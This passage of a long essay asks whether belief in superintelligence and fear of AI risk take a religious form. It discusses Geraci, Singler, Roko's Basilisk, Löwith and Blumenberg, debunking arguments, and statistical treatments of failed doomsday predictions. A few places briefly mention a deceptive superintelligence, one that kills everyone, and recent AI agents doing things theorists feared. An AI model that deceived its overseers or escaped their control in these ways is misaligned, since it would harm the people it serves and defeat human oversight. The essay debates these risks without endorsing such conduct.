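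Blavatsky's planetary spirits and Tsiolkovsky's elected presidents of star systems would fit the definition of the host well. Nothing suggests that Bostrom took the idea from either of them. They claimed to know that such beings exist, while he argues from possibilities. A very large universe makes it likely that other minds exist somewhere, but it is much less clear that they agree on anything, or that anyone on Earth could find out what they want. Someone who thinks the host wants new superintelligences might use the idea to argue against a permanent ban. Bostrom's idea came 59 years after Good's paper, and none of the four premises refers to it.

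The table gives the result for each premise and each added claim, with "resemblance" again as the weakest grade of evidence.

| Premise or claim | Religious precedent | Documented link | What is lost if it is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can exceed human ability | Little; Wallace and Blavatsky held views that count against it | None to these traditions; later writers cite Butler and Good | The whole argument |
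| Their goals may be unintended | The golem and tales of wishes that go wrong | Wiener used both as illustrations | The main argument, though Pueyo's economic version survives |
| Most goals reward resources and resistance | None close | None; the reasoning comes from economics | The reason to expect conflict from machines with very different goals |
| People may fail to stop them | Medieval debates about omnipotence | Resemblance | The step from misbehaviour to lasting disaster |
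| Superintelligence is inevitable | Teilhard's irresistible union; Blavatsky's timetable | Resemblance; the usual reason is competition | Nothing, and the case for acting improves |
| It is humanity's destiny | Teilhard and the cosmists | Turchin quoted Teilhard; Prisco cited Fedorov | A reason to welcome replacement |
| The stakes include all future minds | A universe that God has filled with life | Resemblance; the argument is utilitarian | The priority of AI risk over nearly everything else |
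| Aligned AI would settle history | The Christian millennium; Teilhard's unanimous humanity | Resemblance | The hope of a final answer |
| A cosmic host has norms for AI | God, planetary spirits and Tsiolkovsky's higher beings | Resemblance, though Bostrom allows that the host may be divine | A possible duty to minds beyond the Earth |

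## Does belief in superintelligence have the form of a religion?

Some belief in superintelligence does have the form of a religion. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expect people to move their minds into machines and live forever, follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses quite closely. People who fear that superintelligence will kill everyone write with the same urgency but don't promise that good will win. Both similarities could be real even if no modern writer borrowed from an older one.

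The comparison has become common in the press. Fauria (2025), in *AI apocalypse?*, asks why language about technology sounds increasingly religious. The Immanent Frame's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026) points to the "creedal note" in Andreessen's manifesto, in which "We believe in evolution" appears twice. But anybody can write in the style of a creed. Scholars of religion have looked instead for similarities in what believers expect to happen.

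### Geraci on Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, made the most detailed case. He gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to a group of popular science books, mainly Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near*. He compared these books with 1 Enoch, Paul's letters, the Book of Revelation, and two texts that Jewish authors wrote after the Romans destroyed Jerusalem in the year 70, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch.

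Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found three main elements in the ancient writings: alienation from the present world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, matched these to the modern books and added that both groups of authors think the outcome is certain:

1. In the ancient texts, evil powers make good people suffer. In the modern ones, people suffer because their bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Moravec thought the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst thing about a person's death.
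2. The ancient authors expected God to set up a kingdom free of evil. Moravec and Kurzweil expect a virtual world of immense minds, which will spread through the universe and turn its matter into thought.
3. In God's kingdom, the righteous live in glorified bodies, because sin has tainted their present ones. In the virtual world, people live as software. Machines will also bring back the dead by simulating them.
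4. God has decided all this in advance. Moravec and Kurzweil rely on evolution and the accelerating growth of computing power, and Geraci says their school considers the result morally good as well as inevitable.

In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out that both versions can also have two stages. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the old world passes away. Moravec expects robots to first provide a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden, and minds to leave biology behind only later.

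The third match is the best, because eternal life and the return of the dead are specific hopes that most technical forecasts don't include. The first is much looser. Ancient apocalyptic writers had real oppressors in mind. In 4 Ezra, a lion condemns an eagle representing Rome for its cruelty, and readers who had lived through the fall of Jerusalem may have cared about that judgement more than anything else in the story. Poor memory is a limitation rather than an oppressor, and Kurzweil's future includes no such judgement.

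Geraci says the forecasts matter, whether or not they are plausible, because hopes of salvation give the books an authority that affects funding and public opinion. He therefore wants people to discuss the religious content openly, but he doesn't conclude that the forecasts are false. As evidence of the books' appeal, he mentions that the 2009 Tribeca Film Festival chose a film about Kurzweil as one of 24 from more than 2,200 submissions. The selection shows that Kurzweil interested people, but not that religion was the reason.

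Geraci's comparison with Japan is more useful. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in manufactured things as well as in trees and rivers. Shinto priests often performed a ceremony when Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots. In 1928, some people prayed to a golden automaton that its inventor had built to celebrate the new emperor. Geraci concludes that a country's religious background influences how it receives robots, and that the Western story of escape from the body is only one possibility. That is plausible, but Japan also had labour shortages and decades of comics about friendly robots, and a comparison of two cultures can't separate the effects of these from the effect of religion.

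Geraci goes further and says that Western beliefs about uploading "are the result of" Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. Similarity alone doesn't prove that one set of beliefs came from the other. The people he discusses also differ in what they expect. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

### Singler among the believers

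Geraci worked mainly from books, while Beth Singler, an anthropologist who later worked with Shanahan to study Claude's religious talk, observed what believers do. According to Geraci and Robinson, she argues that anxiety underlies both the hopes and the fears about AI.

Singler found the hopes at a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university. About sixty people came, mostly young men studying philosophy or science. One speaker wanted to end suffering by altering humans to be happier from birth, and people discussed a future in which humanity's descendants leave the Earth. The society that ran the conference was looking for a single rule from which all other ethical decisions would follow. Singler thought this sounded like how believers describe God as the source of all goodness, but the members strongly denied it when she said so.

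Their denial doesn't settle the matter, because people can follow a pattern without noticing it. But the search for a first principle is at least as typical of philosophy as of religion. Jeremy Bentham, for example, also wanted to base ethics on one principle, and God played little part in his thinking.

During the conference, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One speaker was pleased because he had won a bet on when this would happen. Other people wrote online that they were now scared. Singler's emphasis on anxiety explains their fear better than it explains the speaker's pleasure.

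Singler studied fears about superintelligence by reading LessWrong, the rationalist forum. In 2010 a member called Roko imagined a superintelligence so devoted to human welfare that it would punish everyone who had known it might exist and had not helped to build it. It could punish even the dead, by torturing simulated copies of them. The threat would apply only to people who had heard of it, so reading the post was supposedly dangerous. The machine became known as Roko's Basilisk, after the monster that kills with a look. Some members said the idea reminded them of Sunday school, and Singler compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should bet on God because the stakes are infinite.

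The story of Roko's machine includes a hell, a judge and a duty to spread or conceal the message, so it is probably the most religious idea the forum produced, but it is a poor guide to what members generally believe. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, shut down the discussion and said the post had caused some readers psychological harm. In a 2016 survey of the community, about 84 per cent of those who answered the question said they held no religious views.

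Singler also stresses that prophets want people to act. She compares the effective altruists' pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income with a tithe. The likeness is obvious, but many people who take the pledge give to malaria charities, which requires no belief about the end of the world.

### The charge of faith

In 2012 Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, published two chapters by critics who think that belief in the singularity rests on faith.

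The philosopher Diane Proudfoot concentrates on immortality. Suppose a computer makes two perfect copies of Anna's mind. They can't both be Anna, since one can be in Paris while the other is in Rome, and neither has a better claim to be her. Each is therefore only a copy. But making the second copy did nothing to the first, so the first would have been only a copy even without the second. On this argument, a backup creates somebody very like Anna but doesn't let Anna herself survive death.

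Proudfoot suspects that people believe in digital survival for the same reason that others believe in heaven. She cites terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to beliefs that promise some kind of permanence. A large study across many laboratories has since repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and found no effect, which weakens the evidence for the theory. Proudfoot accepts that the psychology of believers doesn't show that the singularity hypothesis is false.

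In a reply, the global brain theorist Francis Heylighen agreed about the likeness and thought the technological hope came directly from the religious one, but he considered Proudfoot's distinctions about identity too fine to matter in practice. Those distinctions would matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to give up a working body for a copy, though they have no bearing on whether machines can outthink people.

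Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello wrote the other chapter, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic". Fideism means holding a belief on faith instead of on reason or evidence. They compare the singularity with the miracles in the Christian creeds, since both are momentous events that nobody alive has observed and that lie far from the present. They find that believers in the singularity have neither a sound argument nor good observations to support their belief, but they don't conclude that it will never happen.

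Their charge fits someone who is sure that the singularity will arrive in 2045, but not someone who thinks it might, because evidence can partly support a forecast without proving it. That evidence has also become much stronger since 2012, now that AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

### Gods, prophets and investors

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski reached a wider audience with a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). Ten years later, Boing Boing recommended it in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*

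Cegłowski called the belief "Religion 2.0". He thought it let atheists enjoy the comforts of faith, because they could imagine building a god without having to believe in one first. The machine knows everything and can do anything, and is either kind or a devil. The danger is always urgent, and the people who warn of it always need money. He also counted four ways in which superintelligence is supposed to defeat death:

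- Medicine could keep a body young for ever.
- A scan could move a person's brain into a computer.
- A machine could rebuild the dead from records and other people's memories.
- If the world is already a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups.

This describes Kurzweil and Tipler well. But Cegłowski says that anyone persuaded by AI risk must also adopt a whole set of other beliefs, including beliefs in uploading and the conquest of the galaxy. Wiener is a counterexample, because he feared machines with badly chosen purposes but didn't offer immortality.

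At least one engineer, Anthony Levandowski, did found a church. Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, set up Way of the Future, whose stated aim was to develop and promote a "Godhead" based on AI. After *Wired* reported on it in 2017, the church became a standard joke about Silicon Valley. Levandowski closed it a few years later and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. In 2023 he said that he was reviving it. The church shows that a person can worship a future machine, but very few people who expect superintelligence expressed interest in joining.

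In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, describes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as having perfected the role of the "reluctant prophet", who warns of a terrible power and insists that he must build it. O'Sullivan argues that such a prophecy raises money, makes ordinary regulation look trivial and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant electronic surveillance. He also thinks the prediction helps to fulfil itself, because investors fund what they believe is coming and researchers follow the funding, leaving other kinds of AI with less money and fewer researchers.

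He compares the theory of superintelligence to medieval theology, "brilliant and intricate" but cut off from real AI systems, though he grants that it clarified questions about control that later proved useful. The comparison was fairer in 2005 than when he made it. Researchers can now run experiments on AI agents, and some of these agents do things the theorists worried about.

O'Sullivan's political argument works well against executives who warn about superintelligence while they race to build it, but less well against Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop the race, or against Wiener and Good, who had no AI company to promote. O'Sullivan also makes the tradition look more uniform than it was. He says von Neumann predicted machines that improve their own design, but Vinge had already doubted that reading of von Neumann's "singularity" remark.

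### Would other fields pass the test?

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes a six-stage pattern: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In Thelot's reading of warnings about AI, mass unemployment is the time of trials, a deceptive superintelligence is the Antichrist, and the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to control it. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties.

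To complete all six stages, Thelot has to combine two groups who disagree. The optimists supply the corrupt present and the utopia, and the pessimists supply the threat. The pattern is also very broad. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last moment. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA noticeably changed one's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, as practice for diverting one. If planetary defence fits the pattern, we can't use the pattern to tell a religion from a sensible precaution.

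A fairer test would use more features and apply them to other fields too. The table does this for climate science and nuclear strategy.

| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Warnings about superintelligence | Climate science | Nuclear strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden break in history | Yes | Yes | Usually | Possible, but most change is gradual | Yes, if there is a war |
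| Urgency | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity saved or lost | The righteous saved, the wicked lost | Saved | All lost, or perhaps all saved | Harmed by degrees | Civilisation could be lost |
| New bodies and eternal life | Yes | Yes | Not required | No | No |
| A revealed text | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Certain victory for good | Yes | Nearly | No | No | No |
| Confidence changes with evidence | Rarely | A little | Often | Yes | Yes |

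Warnings about superintelligence and nuclear strategy share the first three features almost completely. Climate science matches less well, because its forecasts are mostly about how much damage each extra degree of warming will do. Campaigners sometimes speak as if the world will end on a particular date, and Moynihan notes that opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics, but temperature measurements show that the planet is warming.

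Cegłowski opened his talk with an even better example. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos had to consider whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release 17.7 million electronvolts. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction would spread around the world. The physicists calculated that the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion could replace it, and they went ahead. Their question was urgent and concerned the sudden end of humanity, but it was still an ordinary question in physics. As Cegłowski says, they could answer it because they understood nuclear reactions well. Nobody understands minds that well, so forecasts about AI are less certain, but that doesn't make them more religious.

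A clearer difference is that belief in superintelligence has no revealed text. Geraci and Robinson point out that an apocalypse, in the strict sense, is a text. In Revelation, John reports what an angel showed him and ends with a curse on anyone who adds to the book or takes anything away. Rationalists urge newcomers to read Yudkowsky's long essays, but newcomers are free to argue with them, and Yudkowsky abandoned his own early faith that a superintelligence would be good.

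It is harder to say whether believers in superintelligence revise their forecasts as scientists do, since religious groups revise theirs too. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, some of them decided that the prophecy had been fulfilled in heaven, a claim nobody could check. A better question is whether evidence against their forecasts can make believers less confident.

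Forecasts about AI have a mixed record. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before the end of the century, but none did. O'Sullivan complains that experts have been saying since the 1950s that human-level AI is a couple of decades away. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, observes that definitions of general AI are "all over the map", which makes it easy to claim afterwards that a forecast came true. Kurzweil, however, has kept his date for human-level AI at 2029 since 1999, and he may turn out to be right.

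On the other hand, many people who take the danger seriously are not at all sure of it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5 per cent. Such estimates are partly guesswork, but a congregation would usually be much more confident than this in the Second Coming.

People can take superintelligence seriously without even expecting a sudden break. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but regards it as one more step in a long cosmic evolution, no more important than earlier ones.

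### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

Philosophers were debating whether secular beliefs can have the form of a religion before anyone asked this about AI. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress is a secular version of Christian hope. Many ancient Greeks thought that history moved in cycles, while Jews and Christians thought it moved in a single direction, from the creation to a final judgement. In Löwith's view, modern thinkers kept the idea that history has a direction but removed God from it. In Marx, for instance, the working class replaces the chosen people and communism replaces the kingdom of God.

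Moynihan explains that this was meant to be damaging. Modern thinkers claimed to rely on reason alone, and they had no right to that claim if their central idea was a religious one in disguise.

Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in 1964 that the Christian end of the world breaks into history from outside, whereas people make progress themselves, one discovery at a time. Astronomers, for example, could see that their knowledge improved as observations built up over the centuries. Moynihan also cites Blumenberg's point that the end kept failing to arrive, which allowed people to think of history as something they were making.

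Blumenberg still had to explain why theories of progress so often sound religious. He argued that Christianity had taught Europeans to expect answers to very large questions, such as what history is for and how it will end. When people stopped believing the Christian answers, they kept asking the questions. They tried to answer them with the idea of progress, although it had grown out of much smaller questions and could not really answer the large ones. He called this "reoccupation" because a new idea moves into a position that an old one has left empty.

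The two accounts differ on Good's intelligence explosion. If Löwith's applies, the explosion is a secularized Last Judgement, and little of the idea should remain without the religion. If Blumenberg's applies, Good had a limited idea about machines that design machines, and other people later used it to answer questions about death and the purpose of the universe. Blumenberg's account fits much better. Good's reasoning works without any theology, and Kurzweil's waking universe looks very much like an answer to the question of the universe's purpose, which engineers don't need to ask.

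Blumenberg's theory has weaknesses too. People in China and India also asked what happens after death and how the world will end, so Christianity can't be the only source of these questions. It is also hard to imagine what evidence would show that a position was never empty.

### All-powerful minds and the end of everyone

Moynihan sides with Blumenberg and applies the theory to the debate about AI. He thinks people stretch sensible ideas about AI's risks to satisfy needs that religion created and then left unmet.

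His best parallel is the medieval debate about omnipotence, which began among the Ashʿarites, a school of Islamic theology. Theologians worked through disturbing examples, such as Ockham's claim that God could make a person see a star that no longer existed. Some historians think such worries drove Descartes to look for a belief that even an all-powerful deceiver could not make false, and he found it in the fact that he was thinking.

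AI researchers have a similar problem when they ask whether a very capable system is behaving well or only appears to be. But the theologians, who couldn't test or change God, trusted that he was good and would keep to the order he had chosen. Engineers have no reason to assume that an AI system is good, but they can test it and change it.

Moynihan finds another precedent for the split between people who want to delay superintelligence and people who want to hasten it. The Greek words for "perfect" and "end" are closely related, and he argues that Christians long connected the perfection of the mind with the death of the person. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching perfection too quickly. Moynihan contrasts him with the Brethren of the Free Spirit, whom he calls "the spiritual accelerationists of their day". These medieval radicals supposedly believed that they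 could become divine by rejecting all moral rules.

This parallel is weaker. Much of what historians know about the Free Spirit comes from hostile inquisitors, and many doubt that it was ever an organised sect. People have also divided in much the same way, without a theory of perfection, over nuclear power and genetic engineering, where the promised benefits are large and the dangers are serious.

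Moynihan's distinction between apocalypse and extinction counts against the simplest version of the religious comparison. In 4 Ezra, the Messiah reigns for four hundred years and then dies along with everyone else, and the world returns to silence for seven days. It is hard to find a closer ancient match for the fear that everyone will die. But after the silence the earth gives up its dead and God judges them, so their deaths are a stage in the triumph of justice.

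If a superintelligence kills everyone, good people are not rewarded, reckless engineers are not punished, and nobody is left to say that it was unfair. In his 2020 book, Moynihan argued that human extinction in this sense, with nothing after it, is a modern idea that earlier writers had confused with the religious one. He still thinks so, but he now calls existential risk "treacherously well-shaped" to fill the gap that the older beliefs left.

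Moynihan sees the hope that an aligned superintelligence would settle history for good as a return of the old religious story in which history has a final ending. If the only possible futures are extinction and paradise, almost any sacrifice can seem justified to reach paradise. He would rather people aimed to make the world "survivable rather than solved", with room left to disagree about what to do next.

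## Does a religious origin count against an argument?

The astronomer Johannes Kepler thought the solar system was an image of the Trinity. The Sun stood for God the Father, the sphere of the stars for the Son, and the space between them for the Holy Spirit. In 1596 he explained the distances of the six known planets by nesting the five regular solids, such as the cube, between their orbits. In *The Harmony of the World* (1619) he wrote out the notes he believed each planet sang. The same book contains his third law of planetary motion, that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

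Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its year lasts 11.86 Earth years. The cube of 5.2 and the square of 11.86 are both about 141, which anyone can check, whatever they believe about the Trinity. Kepler's model of nested solids came from the same religious convictions, but it was wrong. It fitted the distances only roughly and left no room for Uranus or Neptune. Astronomers kept the law and dropped the solids because of measurements, and they couldn't have made that choice from Kepler's theology.

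Someone who rejected Kepler's third law because of the singing planets would commit the genetic fallacy. Nietzsche came close to recommending it. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Kahane (2011) quotes his view that "historical refutation" is the definitive kind, and that belief in God falls away once scholars know how it arose. Kahane's own example is Karl Marx. Some people have suggested that Marx's theory of alienation came from his painful skin disease, which is said to cause self-loathing. Even if it did, a critic of the theory still has to find something wrong with the reasons Marx gave.

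### When origins do undermine a belief

The origin of a belief sometimes matters a great deal. The psychology paper *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* gives the example of a virus that makes people believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. A person who believes this and then learns that they have the virus should drop the belief, even though they have learned nothing new about sunlight.

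Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Kahane sets out its general form roughly like this:

1. Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't respond to whether the claim is true.
3. The person's belief is therefore unjustified.

The first premise is harder to establish than it seems, because every belief has causes and most of those causes have nothing to do with truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this casts no doubt on relativity. An off-track process debunks a belief only if it explains the belief so fully that evidence played no real part. A person may also adopt a belief for a bad reason and later come to hold it for good ones.

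The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and justifies it. Saying "You just believe that because..." is a criticism only if the cause named has no connection with the truth.

The cases in between are harder. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Harvard philosophers tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed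 him that he might have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, thought that people with good reasons for a belief could simply count the upbringing that led them to it as luck. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) shows the problem with this through an invented experiment in which people watch a video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell her that half the videos contained hidden cues that made everyone who watched them find the data convincing, but they can't tell her which video she saw.

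The participant can't reply that the data were convincing, so she must have been lucky. That answer relies on the judgement that the email gave her reason to doubt. Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't depend on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error isn't enough. The experimenter might also have seen hidden cues at some point in her life, but she has no evidence that she did, while the participant knows there is a one in two chance that she saw them.

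White argued that these cases are worrying only because they reveal disagreement among intelligent people. Vavova disagrees. If a dictator brainwashed everybody into the same opinion, there would be no disagreement, but anyone who found out about the brainwashing would still have a reason to doubt that opinion.

### What the numbers do

Suppose a reader gives a claim about superintelligence a 30 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 3 to 7. The reader then learns that the experts believe it. If the experts are four times as likely to believe the claim when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 12 to 7, or a 63 per cent chance.

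Now a historian shows that the experts' religious culture completely explains their belief, so they would hold it whether or not it were true. The multiplier drops from four to one, and the reader's estimate returns to 30 per cent.

The figure does not fall below 30 per cent. Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative" because they can remove a reason for believing something but don't supply a reason for believing the opposite. A thermometer stuck at 30 degrees, for example, gives no evidence about whether the room is warm or cold.

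If the reader then finds separate evidence, such as an experimental result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds rise to 9 to 7, or 56 per cent. A reader who had dismissed both the experts and the claim would have had no reason to look for that evidence.

Complete explanations are rare, so a partial one is more realistic. Suppose that half the experts weigh the evidence, and believe the claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false, which gives the original multiplier of four. The other half believe it either way because of how they grew up. An expert picked at random then believes the claim 90 per cent of the time if it is true and 60 per cent of the time if it is false. The multiplier is now 1.5, and the reader ends up 39 per cent confident in the claim.

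A reader could end up below 30 per cent for two reasons. Part of the original 30 per cent may have come from the same culture that influenced the experts, in which case the reader should discard that part too. Or the influence may lead people to false beliefs more often than to true ones, as a strong wish might if such wishes rarely come true. Either is possible with superintelligence, but a historian would have to argue for it separately.

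### Are fears of AI a case of this?

A debunker would have to show that religion explains why people fear superintelligence and that evidence plays almost no part. This looks very hard to show for the main argument, because the writers known to have developed it, Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good, reasoned about machines. Western sceptics also share the Christian heritage that is supposed to explain the fear.

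Vavova's rule suggests comparing engineers with the same technical training who grew up in Christian, Hindu and Confucian cultures, which would give better evidence. If only those from Christian cultures expected a superintelligence to arrive suddenly and decide humanity's fate, the others' doubts would give them a good independent reason to worry that they were mistaken. If all three groups gave similar answers, the religious explanation would be much weaker.

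Until somebody does this, many people who believe in AI risk are probably in what *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) calls a "gray case". They have learned something worrying about the origin of a belief, but not worrying enough to justify giving the belief up. Yarandi thinks such people still have a practical reason to respond. One sensible response is to check whether each step of the argument would convince someone who had never hoped for a millennium or feared a Last Judgement.

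### Two hundred failed ends of the world

Many critics argue more simply that people have repeatedly predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such predictions, starting in the first century, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam.

Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, applied the argument to AI. He imagined a man who announces that God is coming to Earth, maybe in 200 years but maybe in 20. The man says that people will have heaven on Earth if they have prepared, and that they will all die or worse if they haven't. Briggs thought most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment had the same form, and he gave arguments of that form almost no weight. He said surveys of experts wouldn't change his mind much either, since believers in earlier prophecies had experts too.

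Under a rule of probability due to the French mathematician Laplace, an attempt that follows *n* failures and no successes has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding. After 200 failed predictions, the next one has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being right.

The rule assumes that the next prediction is of the same kind as the earlier ones. Most of the predictions on the list came from reading scripture or from revelation, so their failure is mainly evidence about those ways of forecasting. A forecast based on how computer programs behave could be just as bad, but the failure of religious predictions doesn't tell us much about it. The list also couldn't include a correct prediction of the end of the world, because nobody would have survived to record it.

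### The secular record

A fairer comparison is with predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. Ben Landau-Taylor reviews these in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). They began in earnest after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Bombers did burn whole cities in the Second World War, but by Landau-Taylor's figures the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets.

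Later generations feared nuclear explosions, then lasting fallout, then a nuclear winter. Others expected overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution or global warming to destroy civilisation. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s.

Baldwin's war brings the total to eight predictions. If all eight count as failures, Laplace's rule gives the ninth a 10 per cent chance. By coincidence, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the same estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) for the chance that AI with the wrong goals causes an existential catastrophe within a century. Laplace's rule gave a result about twenty times lower for the Wikipedia list, and only the choice of predictions has changed since, so the method is too sensitive to that choice to settle much.

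It is also doubtful that some of the eight failed. Nuclear weapons still exist, the planet is still warming, and scientists still disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be. In other cases people acted on the warning, and a warning hasn't failed if acting on it prevented the harm. Landau-Taylor notes that most wealthy countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

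Landau-Taylor is more persuasive about how such beliefs spread. Experts first show, often correctly, that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Somebody then goes from saying it is possible to saying it will happen soon, usually relying on a vivid story or a complicated model with weak assumptions. Journalists and novelists drop the remaining caveats. After twenty or thirty years people get tired of waiting and lose interest, often without anyone having refuted the original argument. He thinks the present fear of AI fits this pattern, but accepts that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits and that technology's destructive power grows over time.

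### Does the comparison with religion add anything?

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religious studies, makes religion central to the argument from past failures. The student compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, and concludes, based partly on Geraci's work, that the AI researchers are more like the evangelicals. Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next century at about 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of his estimate for AI. The student thinks so large a gap is unjustified, though the essay doesn't deny that AI is dangerous.

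Its best evidence is about track records. Seventeen climate models published between 1970 and 2000 all correctly projected warming, and ten came close to the actual rate. AI researchers had done much worse. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported that most people in the field were disappointed with 25 years of work. Japan spent $850 million on its Fifth Generation project, which ended quietly in 1992.

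This is a sensible way to compare two groups of forecasters, but it does not depend on the resemblance to religion. The climate scientists' models would have matched measured temperatures just as well if their papers had used religious language.

The record has also changed since the student wrote. Readers were already pointing out then that some recent forecasts had underestimated the pace of AI progress, and AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. The earlier disappointments were about timing, so they are a reason to distrust confident dates but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do if it arrived.

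A new theory also cannot have a track record. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees. This was long before anyone had detected such a warming, so people in 1900 could judge his prediction only by his physics. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015.

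One of Briggs's readers replied with other warnings that would have sounded absurd. In 1942 a physicist might have warned that atomic weapons were coming, perhaps in ten years or perhaps in a hundred, and that humanity could die out if it didn't prepare. In 1519 a scout might have told the Aztec court that strangers in giant boats had landed on the coast, and some priests might have taken them for a returning god. The priests' forecasts had a terrible record, but in 1521 the Aztec capital fell to the strangers and their local allies. These examples are as carefully selected as the failures on Wikipedia, but they show that a story can sound like a prophecy and still describe a real danger.

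Briggs later softened his position. He still thought that claims about an AI messiah were very likely wrong, but he suggested that people from Christian and similar cultures may use messianic language because that is how they know to express large hopes and fears. He added that this is no reason to be complacent about AI. Blumenberg's theory of reoccupation leads to much the same view.

### No survivors, no record

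Another reply to the argument from failed prophecies is that if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a short essay responding to Briggs, borrows this idea from Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who call the effect an "anthropic shadow".

Suppose that a certain kind of disaster has a chance *p* of happening in some period, and that people have a chance *q* of surviving it. Among the worlds that still have people in them, the share that went through the disaster is

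*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 50 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, half of all worlds suffer the disaster, but only about 9 per cent of the worlds with historians record it. If nobody can survive the disaster, that share is zero, however high *p* is.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to few of the failed predictions. Baldwin and Ehrlich described disasters that would have left plenty of witnesses, and people would have noticed the Second Coming. The effect matters only for predictions of complete extinction. Even then, it only makes humanity's survival to date less reassuring, and doesn't show that any of the prophets were nearly right.

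Philosophers also dispute whether the silence is reassuring at all. If a safe kind of world had a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each century and a dangerous kind had a 90 per cent chance, any historian alive after a century in either would report that humanity had never died out. But 99 per cent of the safe worlds would still have historians, compared with 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. If people may treat their own existence as evidence, it favours the safe kind of world by about ten to one, but if they have to take it for granted, it favours neither. Philosophers have argued for decades about which approach is right without agreeing.

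Geologists can partly get round the problem for asteroids and giant volcanoes by looking for near misses. Researchers cannot do the same for superintelligence, because no earlier civilisation is known to have built one.

### The critics have ancestors too

Kahane points out that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. If a religious origin counts against the belief in superintelligence, it should also count against the beliefs of its critics, many of which have religious origins too.

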